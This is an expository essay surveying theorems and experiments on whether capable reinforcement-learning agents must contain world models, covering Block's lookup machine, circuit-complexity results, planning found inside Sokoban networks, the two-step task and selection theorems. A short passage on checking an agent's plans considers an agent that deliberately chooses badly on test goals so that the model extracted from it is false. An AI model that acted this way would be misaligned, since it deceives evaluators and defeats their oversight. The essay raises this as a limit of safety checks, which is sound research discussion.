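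These environments are all small, and Letcher and colleagues have not tried P-learning on very large finite ones. Their theorems don't cover agents that see only part of the state. For continuous environments with random outcomes, their proofs cover only policies that ignore the goal. They do not propose the method as a replacement for model-based learning. P-learning also requires an agent that has Q-values. If the agent stores only the list "right, right", an outsider has no Q-values to put on the right-hand side of the equations.

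## Whether information in a policy amounts to a model the agent has

The P-learning method of Letcher and colleagues and the ten-try goals of Theorem 1 both let an outsider compute a transition function from an agent that may never have computed one. For example, an agent could be a lookup-table policy with a correct entry for every multi-step goal that the proof uses, like the slippery corridor's table that switches from "left" to "right" at k = 3. An outsider can compute the transition function from such a table, but the agent only finds the entry for its current goal and does what the entry lists.

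One answer is that the table contains a model because it contains the information. Richens and colleagues write that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model. On this view, it doesn't matter how the information is stored, just as a compressed photograph is still a photograph. And since the unpacking procedure is the same for every environment, everything specific to the corridor must come from the table.

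The other answer is that the table has no model because nothing in it makes predictions. If the agent is given a goal with eleven tries instead of ten, the table has no entry for it and the agent can do nothing. The outsider who has worked out the probability of 0.3 can calculate that the choice should again switch at k = 3. Only the outsider has a model, although all of the outsider's evidence came from the agent. A logbook of 10,000 moves in the corridor also holds enough information to estimate the transition function, but few people would say the logbook has a model.

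Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one, so their theorem does not settle whether the agent has a model.

### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block raised the same problem about intelligence in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to, say, an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. After each line the judge types, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line. Its answers would be as good as a person's, but Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it, so no list of what a system would say or do can settle the question.

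One objection is that the intelligence of any program comes from its programmers. Block replied that an ordinary program can work out answers its programmers never considered, whereas his machine only repeats theirs. The corridor table would likewise only repeat an engineer's answers if an engineer who knew the probability filled it in. But someone without that knowledge could also fill it in, by trying both opening moves a thousand times for each k and writing down whichever succeeded more often. The table would very probably be right except where the two moves' chances of success are close, and nobody would have estimated a transition probability.

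Daniel Dennett and others answered Block by pointing to the size of the list. If each turn allowed only ten sensible sentences, a conversation of a hundred turns would have 10^100 versions, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber later argued that a modest limit on a machine's memory is enough to rule out such lists, so passing a long conversational test can still be strong evidence of intelligence. Block had accepted that nobody could build his machine, but thought its mere possibility refuted any behavioural definition of intelligence.

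Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. A lookup table too large to exist is a fair counterexample to a claim about what "has a model" means, but we can ignore it when asking what a capable agent in the real world is likely to contain.

### The size of the table

A table with an entry for every goal is impossible to build even for the corridor, which by Cifuentes's formula has far more goals of depth 2 than the universe has atoms, though many of those goals are equivalent. Smaller sets of goals allow an exact comparison. The figures below are for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The sizes in bits are not from any of the papers and assume about 2.3 bits to pick one of five actions and 10 bits for each probability.

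| What the agent stores | Entries | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best action for one fixed destination | 20 | 46 |
| Best action for each of 20 destinations | 400 | 930 |
| Transition function | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| Best action for every set of next-state targets | 20,971,520 | 49 million |

The 1,900 comes from 20 × 5 × 19, since the 20 probabilities for each state and action must add to 1, which leaves 19 free. A table for one destination is about 400 times smaller than the transition function, and the table for every target set is about 2,500 times larger. The gap widens quickly as environments grow, and with 100 states the transition function has 49,500 free numbers while the table for every target set has about 10^32 entries.

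An agent therefore saves memory by storing actions if it has few goals, and by storing something from which it can compute actions when needed if it has very many. What it stores in the second case need not be an accurate model. For next-state targets, the best action depends only on the differences between the five actions' probabilities, and multiplying all the differences in a state by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best. Storing the differences up to this scaling takes 75 numbers per state, or 1,500 in total, which is a fifth less than the transition function. An agent under pressure to save memory would drop the other 400 numbers, which are exactly what an outsider would need to recover the probabilities. This fits Theorem 2, under which choices among one-step goals don't bound any single probability.

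With long goals, saving memory does lead towards the probabilities. The eleven entries for the ten-try goals are left three times and then right eight times, so an agent can replace them with the number 3 and the rule "go left if k is smaller". Dividing 3 by ten gives the estimate of 0.3. For all 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, the full table holds 22,000 opening moves, while the shortened version holds 2,000 whole numbers from 0 to 10. The shortest version of the table is more or less a rough transition function. If the agent also has to handle goals with a hundred tries, where the switch comes at k = 30, it can save more memory by storing one number for both and multiplying it by the number of tries. It is then using the number as a probability.

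None of this proves that capable agents have models. Memory is only one of several constraints. An agent that stores a transition function also needs time to plan with it, so an agent with plenty of memory and little time to choose an action might do better with a partial table.

### Simple rules and complicated values

The size of the smallest machine that can compute a function is a better basis for comparing neural networks than a count of entries, because networks do not store their knowledge as lists. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, measured this size with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that take a string of bits as input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. They asked which functions have circuits of fixed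 depth whose size grows only polynomially with the number of input bits.

The opening example amounts to a row of n lamps. An action names two lamps and flips both, and the agent gets a reward for each move it makes while all the lamps are off. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute the next state, because whether a lamp is on after a move depends only on whether it was on before and whether the action named it. The value of a state is harder to compute. Every move changes the number of lit lamps by two or leaves it the same, so an agent that starts with three lit lamps can never switch them all off, while an agent that starts with four can. The value is above zero exactly when the number of lit lamps is even. By a theorem from 1984, no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can tell whether a long string contains an even number of ones, so no such circuit can compute Q* either.

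Zhu and colleagues prove the same for a broader family, in which a pointer moves along the row and the agent chooses at each step whether to flip the lamp at the pointer or move on. The result also holds for nearly all versions in which flips work only when the lamps satisfy a randomly chosen condition of a certain kind. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further, constructing environments whose rules and rewards have small circuits of fixed depth but whose optimal values are NP-complete to compute. Nobody knows an efficient method for any NP-complete problem.

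The lamp example is limited in two ways. It depends largely on fixed depth, because a deeper circuit can check whether the number of lit lamps is even with a single pass along the row. It also has an easy policy that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss. An agent plays perfectly if it switches off any two lit lamps at every move, and names the same lamp twice when none are lit. This policy has a small circuit of fixed depth, so the agent needs neither Q* nor a model. The theorems compare a model with a Q-function, but an agent that stores its policy directly can sometimes avoid both.

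Zhu and colleagues also trained networks of the same size, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to predict the next state, the reward and the Q-values for five simulated robots. The Q-values had by far the largest error on every robot. Part of this gap may come from how they measured error. They divided each error by the average square of the quantity to predict, so a network can score well on the next state by copying its input, as with the Reacher arm.

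The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can compute the exact value of most positions. A learner with limited capacity may therefore find it easier to store the rules than the values. But an agent that knows only the rules has to do some of the work of computing values each time it chooses a move.

### Planning inside a model-free Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a good place to look for such an agent. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues built a network called DRC for games like this. It has a memory cell for every square of the board and updates these cells several times before each move. It became very good at Sokoban through model-free training alone.

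In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a model-free network plans. They trained one for 250 million moves and counted it as planning if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result. Their definition does not require an explicit world model.

They guessed that the network might keep track of two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it, with "never" as a possible answer for each. They then trained very simple probes to read these answers from the 32 numbers that a layer of the network's memory holds for the square. The right answers depend on what the agent does later in the level. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the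 board, so the memory held information about the agent's future moves that was hard to read from the board.

The decoded answers form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Bush and colleagues saw these paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and saw the network replace a short, blocked route with a longer one. When they made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it fifteen extra memory updates, the decoded plan predicted the agent's eventual actions more and more accurately.

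To test whether the plan affects behaviour, they designed levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to a square at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They compared the trained probes with random patterns of similar strength:

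| Memory layer changed | Agent's own route, trained probe | Agent's own route, random pattern | A box's route, trained probe | A box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied widely between patterns, but the gap was large almost everywhere and smallest for boxes in the first layer. The plans also became readable at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

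This is strong evidence that the network has a plan and follows it, but weaker evidence that it has a transition function. A plan lists what the agent will do, and a lookup table could in principle store whole plans. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples of decoded paths.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, come closer to finding the transition function. They read the connection weights of another DRC network directly and found that individual memory channels each stand for moving in one direction from a square. The weights connecting these channels extend a path one square at a time, to the square where the move would lead. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model.

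When they erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels that the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. They also used their account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. It solved a 40 × 40 level after they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times stronger.

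Unlike a lookup table, the network stores the effect of moving right once and applies it to every square of every board, so it can use the rule on boards it has never seen. Much of this ability comes from the architecture, though, which its designers built to apply the same weights at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the activity along a path resembles a Q-function in some respects, because it marks a move as good or bad and spreads that evaluation backwards. The network is therefore neither clearly model-based nor clearly model-free.

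*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies the same kind of decoding to newer recurrent networks, comparing one that does four layers of computation per move with one that does two. The four-layer network starts with a more complete plan, but the two-layer network catches up within a few moves and solves nearly as many levels. This suggests that the two-layer network keeps planning while it acts.

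All of this evidence comes from Sokoban and closely related games. Bush and colleagues report similar findings for a network of a different design and for a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether the same would happen with agents and environments of any kind.

### A small table that imitates planning

Neuroscientists usually can't read a subject's plans from its memory, so they have to infer from choices whether an animal or a person uses a model. Many use the two-step task. On each trial, the subject chooses between actions A and B. A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b 30% of the time, and B has the reverse probabilities. In each state, the subject makes another choice, which gives a reward with a probability that drifts over time.

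Suppose the subject chooses A, reaches b by the unusual transition, and gets a reward there. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a reward followed A. A learner with a model works out that b is now more attractive and that B is the better way to reach it, so it switches to B. Researchers therefore treat switching after a rewarded unusual transition as a sign of a model.

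Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that the sign can mislead. Planning gave no advantage in the original task, where the planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and the simple learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports no benefit from planning on this task. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a version with clearer differences. In it, the usual transition happens 80% of the time and each state offers a single action. One state gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap from time to time. In this version, the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the simple learner on 59.4%.

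They then gave a model-free learner a richer description of its situation. It treated each choice as taking place in one of four states, defined by where the last trial had ended and whether it had paid. The learner settled on a fixed table:

| What happened on the last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in a | A |
| Reward in b | B |
| No reward in a | B |
| No reward in b | A |

An agent using this table switches actions after an unusual transition and a reward, just as a planner does. By a rough calculation that isn't in the paper, it should earn a reward on about 61% of trials. It picks the better action on 80% of trials and is rewarded on 68% of those. On the rest, it picks the worse action and is rewarded 32% of the time. Akam and colleagues found that the strategy did better than their other model-free learners.

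Choices over several trials distinguish the planner from the table. The planner's choice depends on the last several trials, with older trials counting for less, while the table's choice depends only on the last one. Another agent that Akam and colleagues tested is harder to distinguish from the planner. It keeps a running estimate of which state currently gives more reward and uses a fixed rule to choose an action from that estimate. It earned about as much reward as the planner and showed the same pattern over many trials, and Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting a model of each agent to the choices and checking which fitted better. This agent has a model of how the rewards change, but no model of where A and B lead.

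The four-entry table is a real example of the problem that Block's machine raised in theory, and it is small enough to learn. An outsider who knew how the rewards work could infer from the table that A leads to a more often than B does, but the agent cannot revise that fact separately from its habits. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the usual and unusual transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, all four entries are wrong, but a planner that keeps its transition estimates up to date can adjust. Changing the environment is often a better test of whether an agent has a model than watching it for longer in the same environment.

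### What interventions on an agent can show

Researchers with access to a network's internals can also change a representation inside it and see whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues object that using this test to establish that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. The test expects the agent to adapt sensibly to the change, which amounts to assuming that it stays competent under interventions. By an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent that copes with a large enough range of such changes must already have a causal model of its environment, so the test assumes what it was supposed to show.

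Suppose researchers find a number inside a network that they take to be its estimate of 0.3 for going right from A. They change it to 0.8 and test the agent on the ten-try goals, where a competent agent with that belief would now switch at k = 8. If the agent doesn't, researchers who were already sure that it has a model and acts on it will conclude only that they changed the wrong number, and they will keep looking until something works.

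Researchers can avoid the circle by testing whether the agent is competent after the change instead of assuming it. They can state beforehand what should happen, and compare the change with random ones of the same strength, as Bush and colleagues did. If the switch moves to 8 for ten tries and to 80 for a hundred, and random changes do nothing similar, then the agent's behaviour depends on one internal quantity as it would on a probability. A lookup table would fail this test, because making it act as if the probability were 0.8 would mean rewriting five separate entries for the ten-try goals alone, and then every affected entry for every other goal.

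Bush and colleagues' interventions are less open to the objection because they changed the agent's plan, not its representation of the board. For the same reason, they show that the network acts on a plan but not whether it relies on a transition function. A more direct experiment would be to alter Taufeeque and colleagues' path-extending weights so that the weights for moving right extend a path to the wrong square. If the weights work as a transition function, the network should then make plans that would succeed in a game where moving right had that effect. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since the network may store the same fact in more than one place.

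## What selection theorems can claim about capable AI

Experiments on a network's internals can show how that network works, but researchers have to start again with each new system. A theorem about every sufficiently capable agent would also cover systems that nobody has built yet. This hope motivates the research programme in Wentworth's forum post *Selection Theorems* (2021), which gave such results their name.

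Wentworth asks what parts an agent has, which may include a goal, a model of the world or a procedure for searching through plans. For each part, one can ask what kind of object it is, what it exchanges with the other parts and how it relates to the physical machine. Training, natural selection and markets all favour agents that perform well, so if good performance requires a certain part, they should tend to produce agents that have it. For example, animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and Wentworth suggests looking for a general theorem that explains this.

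The best-known results are the coherence theorems. They assume that no other strategy would clearly beat an agent's way of betting, and they reach much the same conclusion as Savage's theorem. Wentworth admits that these theorems fall well short of what the programme needs, because they assume a world made of ready-made bets and describe how the agent behaves rather than what is inside it.

A reader's review of the post compares selection theorems to a result in computer science. Any program that sorts n items only by comparing them in pairs needs roughly n log n comparisons in the worst case, on any hardware and in any programming language. The comparison is also apt because both results have limited scope. A program that sorts small whole numbers by counting how often each one occurs can be faster, because it never compares two items. This doesn't contradict the sorting theorem, which doesn't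 cover such programs, just as Theorem 1 doesn't cover an agent with a single goal.

### Why the variety of tasks matters

Conant and Ashby's theorem covers even a regulator that always does the same thing. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth has the regulator receive some data about the system and choose what to remember before it learns which task it faces. It then has to act using its memory and the task description.

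Suppose an agent inspects a corridor in the morning and has to run an errand in the evening. What it sees in the morning justifies a probability of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9 that the floor will be wet. The agent can take the corridor or the stairs, and the corridor is better if the probability of a wet floor is below some threshold. The threshold is lower for errands where slipping would be worse, such as carrying a tray of glasses rather than a newspaper.

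| Thresholds of the possible errands | Morning probabilities the agent can treat alike | Memory states needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | All four | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 with 0.4, and 0.6 with 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.6 with 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | None | 4 |

The building, the morning's evidence and the standard of performance are the same in every row. Only the set of errands changes, so it determines how much the agent has to remember. In the top row, the corridor is always the better choice, so the agent doesn't have to remember anything.

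Wentworth's proof generalises this. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior (the same probabilities for the system's state), the same choices are best in every task, so an agent that stores as little as possible won't distinguish them. Now suppose that for any two different posteriors, the best choice differs in at least one task. An agent that confused the two would do worse on that task. An agent that stores only what it needs to choose optimally must therefore distinguish two sets of data exactly when their posteriors differ.

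The result assumes that the agent makes the best possible decisions and uses as little memory as possible. Without the memory condition, the agent could store everything it observed. The agent must also not know the task in advance, since otherwise it could store only what that task requires. A neural network fits these assumptions loosely, with its training data as the observations, its weights as the memory and a new input as the task. But training doesn't find the best possible decisions or the smallest possible memory.

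Even in the bottom row of the table, the agent could label its memory states 1 to 4 and look up the right choice for each label and errand. The repaired theorem therefore shows that the agent must keep the information a posterior contains, but not that it must use that information to make predictions.

*What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* gives an informal reason to expect prediction to replace a stored list of actions. An agent with such a list has good actions for a limited number of situations and treats each new situation like the nearest stored one. This works if similar situations call for similar actions and the new one is close enough to something in the list. If the environment keeps producing situations far from every entry, the agent would do better to work out what situation it is in and then compute an action. Much depends on what counts as similar.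 In the post's example, rearranging the distant galaxies would change the universe enormously but hardly affect the best plan for a newly built AI, whereas replacing its human builders with another species would change the plan completely. The post argues only that an environment that keeps producing unfamiliar situations puts pressure on the agent to build a model. It declines to conclude that the agent would also search for ways to reach a goal.

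### Changing the environment instead of the goal

Wentworth varied the task, while Richens and Everitt (2024) varied the environment in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Under their theorem, an adaptable agent must have a causal model, meaning that it must know which variables influence which others.

Suppose that pressing a button in the corridor turns on both a lamp and a bell half the time, and otherwise leaves both off. An agent that knows these probabilities can plan perfectly for any goal involving the lamp and the bell. But the transition function is the same whether the lamp sets off the bell or the bell sets off the lamp. If an electrician wires the lamp to stay on, the bell will always ring in the first case, but still only half the time in the second. An agent needs to know which case it is in to adapt to the rewiring, but not to pursue goals while the wiring stays as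 it is. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. So an agent could satisfy the premises of Theorem 1 at every depth and still fail after a small change to the wiring.

### Random choices and hidden states

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the full state. Cifuentes drops both assumptions, but the resulting theorem requires δ to be below one half and guarantees less accuracy. The limit on δ is needed because an agent that tosses a coin on each of the slippery corridor's ten-try goals succeeds exactly half the time, since any number of successes satisfies exactly one of its two options. No agent can do more than twice as well, so the coin-tosser meets a regret bound of δ = 0.5 on these goals without knowing anything about the corridor. For an optimal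 agent, ten tries and a true probability of 0.3, the error could be as large as 0.32, compared with 0.145 in Theorem 1. With a hundred tries, the figures are about 0.07 and 0.05.

Cifuentes also proves that the result still holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every position looks identical. An agent that moves at random will eventually have gone right from A as often as the goal requires. Because the goals have no deadline, this is as good as any other strategy, although the agent never finds out whether it has succeeded. It needs knowledge only for its opening move, which commits it to "at most k successes" or "more than k". It could acquire that knowledge only from someone who sees the true state, such as a trainer who rewards it for succeeding. Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to the true state. If they referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in such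 a world wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities.

His remaining result uses simpler goals. The agent chooses between two sequences, an unbroken run of successes or an unbroken run of failures, as in Richens and colleagues' experiment, rather than between long lists of sequences. By his formulas, this cuts the number of depth-2 goals in the corridor from roughly 2^4096 to roughly 2^24, or 17 million. The error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer, in proportion to log n / n.

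### Average regret and the betting argument

All of these results so far assume that the agent does reasonably well on every goal in some set. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi assumes only that it does well on average. The argument treats each goal as a bet between two options. Suppose the agent picks the worse option with probability w. Its regret is then

δ = w × (chance of the better option − chance of the worse option) / (chance of the better option)

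In the slippery corridor with k = 2, "at most two successes" has a chance of 0.383 and "more than two" a chance of 0.617, so the regret is 0.38 × w, where w is the probability that the agent picks the worse option. An agent with a regret of at most 5% on this bet therefore picks the worse option at most 13% of the time. With k = 5, the chances are 0.953 and 0.047, and the same regret means it picks the worse option at most 5% of the time. When the two options are almost equally good, the regret is close to zero whatever the agent does, so we learn almost nothing from the bet.

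Nayebi's Theorem 1 adds up these constraints over n + 1 values of k and over all combinations of state, action and next state. If δ̄ is the average regret, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most

2t × (average of √(p(1 − p)/n)) + δ̄/c + terms of order 1/n

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). The number γ, anywhere between 0 and ½, marks how close to an even chance a bet has to be before one ignores it. The first term allows for the bets one ignores, and the δ̄/c term for mistakes on the rest.

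This bound is much weaker than it looks, because most transitions in a large environment never happen. Suppose an environment has 20 states, each action has five equally likely outcomes, and the agent's average regret is 5% on goals with a hundred tries. The bound is then at least 0.11 for any γ. But guessing 0 for every transition probability gives an average error of only 0.05, since the 20 probabilities for each state and action add up to 1. The bound is always larger than the average regret δ̄, so it can improve on this guess only if δ̄ is below 1 divided by the number of states, which is 0.1% for 1,000 states.

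The proof is sound, but an agent can have low average regret without knowing anything about its environment. Like the agent that bet against every transition, one that always chooses "at most k" in a deterministic environment with 1,000 states has an average regret of just under 0.1%. (These calculations are not in the paper.) One remedy is to choose bets so that the likely answer is "yes" for many of them and "no" for many others. Nayebi imposes a condition like this in the part of the paper on hidden states.

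In the partially observed setting, the agent sees only observations, and each test is a series of actions with a set of possible observations that might follow. The agent bets on whether one of them will occur. Low average regret forces it to pick the likelier side on most tests that aren't close to even, but it doesn't force anything more precise. Suppose a screen will show 0 forever with probability r and 1 forever otherwise. The best bets are the same whether r is 0.51 or 0.99, so nobody could recover r from them.

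Bets at known odds solve this, as the button did in the corridor. Nayebi lets the agent choose between the test and a lottery, using K lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning. The average squared error of the recovered probability is then at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the agent's average regret. With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 for an optimal agent, but it could be as high as 0.15 if the average regret is 1%.

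Another theorem is about memory. Suppose the agent at B sees whether the door at the end of the corridor is locked, then returns to A, where it can't see the door. If its memory is the same in both cases, it will bet the same way on whether the door will open. But the right bets are opposite, so its probabilities of betting wrong in the two cases add up to 1. If the door opens at least three times in four when it looked unlocked and at most one time in four when it looked locked, the agent's average regret over the two cases is at least one third. An agent with lower average regret must remember something about the door. This partly answers a question Richens and colleagues left open about what agents have to learn when they can't see everything.

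Nayebi contrasts these results with two other 2026 papers that focus on recovering a model when the agent sees the full state. They are *Information-Theoretic Analysis of World Models in Optimal Reward Maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair) and *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues). The table compares the other results.

| Result | What varies | How well the agent must do | Covers random choices | Covers hidden state | What follows |
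|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Tasks that distinguish any two posteriors | As well as possible, with the least memory | Yes | Yes | Memory equivalent to the posterior |
| Richens and Everitt | The environment | Regret bound for every change | No | No | A causal model |
| Richens and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Sequences of sub-goals up to a given depth | Regret bound below 1 for every goal | No | No | Each transition probability, within an error |
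| Cifuentes, long lists of sequences | The same | Regret bound below ½ for every goal | Yes | Yes, if goals name true states | The same, with a larger error |
| Cifuentes, two sequences | Choices between two sequences | Optimal, or regret bound below ½ | No | No | The same, with an error that shrinks faster |
| Nayebi, full state visible | Bets on n tries of each transition | Low average regret | Yes | No | Transition probabilities, within an average error |
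| Nayebi, state partly hidden | Bets on future observations | Low average regret | Yes | Yes | The likelier side of each bet, or its probability if the odds vary |

Richens and colleagues bound the error on each transition separately, which a bound on the average error can't do. Someone worried about one dangerous action would want a bound on the error for that action's transitions.

### What the tests leave out

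The door's colour is as easy to see as its lock, but if none of the bets depends on the colour, the agent can forget it without any loss. The memory theorem shows that the agent must remember the lock because some bets depend on it. Nayebi makes the general point that no representation theorem can show that an agent must keep apart internal states that its goals never test.

The paper's more surprising conclusions also follow from the choice of tests. If the tests fall into separate blocks, a good agent needs information about each block. If the same question has opposite answers in different circumstances, the agent has to track the circumstances, which Nayebi compares to the role of emotions in animals. Two agents that do well on the same tests, and store no more than the tests require, must have equivalent memories, but agents with different jobs need not resemble each other.

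Myopic goals and destinations without deadlines are limited in what they can reveal for the same reason. When someone claims that capable agents must have some internal structure, it's worth asking which task a capable agent without that structure would fail.

### What one would have to measure in present systems

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons for language-model agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR estimates it from a sample of software tasks. An agent with a long time horizon may not be the kind of long-horizon agent that the theorems describe.

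Success at long tasks may not be enough for the theorems to apply, because they measure length in sub-goals, not hours. A programming task that would take a person ten hours can come down to a single sub-goal, such as making a set of tests pass, with unlimited attempts. Success at such tasks need not reveal any transition probability. Each task may also have its own environment, whereas the theorems need many goals in the same one. And if every task in the sample is solvable, completing half of them means an average regret of about 0.5. Cifuentes's result for agents that choose at random, as language models usually do, no longer holds at that level.

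A better test would start from one environment, such as a copy of a company's system for releasing software. To measure how often a release at peak hours crashes the server, the researchers would run the release several hundred times without the agent. They would then let the agent choose between making the release, which counts as a success if the server stays up, and entering a lottery with known odds of success. If the agent switches to the lottery once the odds pass 90%, it is treating the chance of a crash as about 10%. Testing a thousand such events with ten lotteries each would take 10,000 choices. The results should list the events tested, because the test supports no conclusions about others.

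The researchers would have to record what the agent chose, not only whether it succeeded. In Cifuentes's two-sequence goals, for example, a run of a hundred failures, each with probability 0.7, happens about three times in 10^16 attempts. Nobody could measure an agent's regret on such a goal by counting successes.

Nayebi suggests that bets at known odds could work for frontier agents in open-ended settings, because each bet stands on its own and requires no assumptions about how the environment changes. But the result is a list of separate predictions, which can't simulate a plan from start to finish. One theorem in the paper recovers equations for updating the predictions from one step to the next, but it assumes that the updates are linear, which Nayebi expects to hold only in restricted workflows that can be reset.

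Language-model agents also learn during a task. An agent that can try a release on a test server before committing may do well without knowing anything in advance about this company's servers. The goals in Theorem 1 prevent such experiments by making the agent commit with its first move. If it could experiment first, its choices would reveal what it had just learned and stored in working memory, which may be very different from what training had put in its weights.

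Among existing agents, those trained to follow goals in linear temporal logic may come closest to meeting the theorem's premises. Richens and colleagues use this formal language to express sub-goals and deadlines. Several of these agents can pursue new goals in the language without further training. Richens and colleagues propose extracting models from them to find errors in their behaviour.

### Checking an agent's plans

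Several proposals for AI safety depend on an accurate model of the environment, for example to verify that a plan is safe before an agent carries it out. Richens and colleagues worry that model-free agents will become capable in environments that people can't yet model, so they want to extract a model from the agent. They expect the most serious safety problems on long-horizon goals, where the theorem also guarantees the most accurate models.

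The guarantee does not cover an agent that is extremely good at only one thing. A system that only looks for flaws in software, or only proposes new molecules, could be dangerous without meeting a regret bound on a wide range of goals. Developers who deliberately keep an agent short-sighted to limit its planning also lose the guarantee that someone could extract its model. They could train the agent to bet at known odds, and its bets would reveal some probabilities, but only for the events in the bets.

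The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal the outsider gives it, and much of the concern about advanced AI is that it might not. An agent that pursued the test goals faithfully but misbehaved elsewhere would still reveal an accurate model, which the outsider could use to predict where the agent's plans lead. But an agent that deliberately chose badly on the test goals would reveal a false model, and the outsider could not detect this without already knowing something about the environment.

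The extracted model also can't settle some questions about harm. On a common view, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, but Nayebi proves that the transition function doesn't in general determine what would have happened without the action. Suppose whether the lamp lights depends on a hidden coin toss. In one building, it lights whenever the coin lands heads. In another, it lights on heads if the agent goes right and on tails if the agent goes left. The lamp lights half the time in both buildings whatever the agent does, so their transition functions are identical. But if the agent goes right and the lamp lights, then in the first building it would also have lit if the agent had gone left, and in the second it would have stayed dark.

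### How general a useful agent has to be

The slogan "no model-free path to general agents" is true if "general agent" means one that meets the regret bound on goals with many steps. It isn't a theorem under a looser definition, such as the ability to do most paid work. Someone could still defend the slogan by arguing that any agent useful enough to matter economically will also meet the stricter definition.

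Most of this reply comes from Richens and colleagues. The goals they consider include following instructions, which they describe as the kind of goal-directed behaviour people typically want from AI. It also helps that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals. They also suggest that an animal would need to meet such a bound if it had only one chance at a task because failure could kill it. An employer might demand the same of a machine when a task allows no second attempt.

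One of their examples makes the reply more convincing than they do. A maintenance robot can either repair a faulty machine, which takes several steps that must each work the first time, or look for an engineer. If it finds an engineer 70% of the time and each repair step works 95% of the time, a six-step repair succeeds 73.5% of the time and a seven-step repair 69.8% of the time. An optimal robot therefore does the six-step repair itself and looks for an engineer when a repair takes seven steps. An outsider who knew the 70% figure, and knew that all the steps were equally reliable, could infer from these two decisions that each step works between 94.2% and 95.0% of the time. The robot's choices thus reveal a transition probability to within one percentage point, even though nobody designed its job as a test.

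Not every job is like this, since a great deal of office and software work allows retries, drafts and undoing. As with the robot on the stairs, free retries would remove any need to know how reliable the steps were. Even where mistakes are expensive, the robot's decisions reveal only how the repairs compare with fetching an engineer, and nothing about the lift it never takes or the chemicals it never handles. Useful work therefore seems likely to force an agent to model parts of its environment, mainly those where it has to weigh one risk against another and gets only one chance. That falls short of the complete transition function in Theorem 1, so model-free methods could still produce agents that are valuable in many jobs without being general in the theorem's sense.
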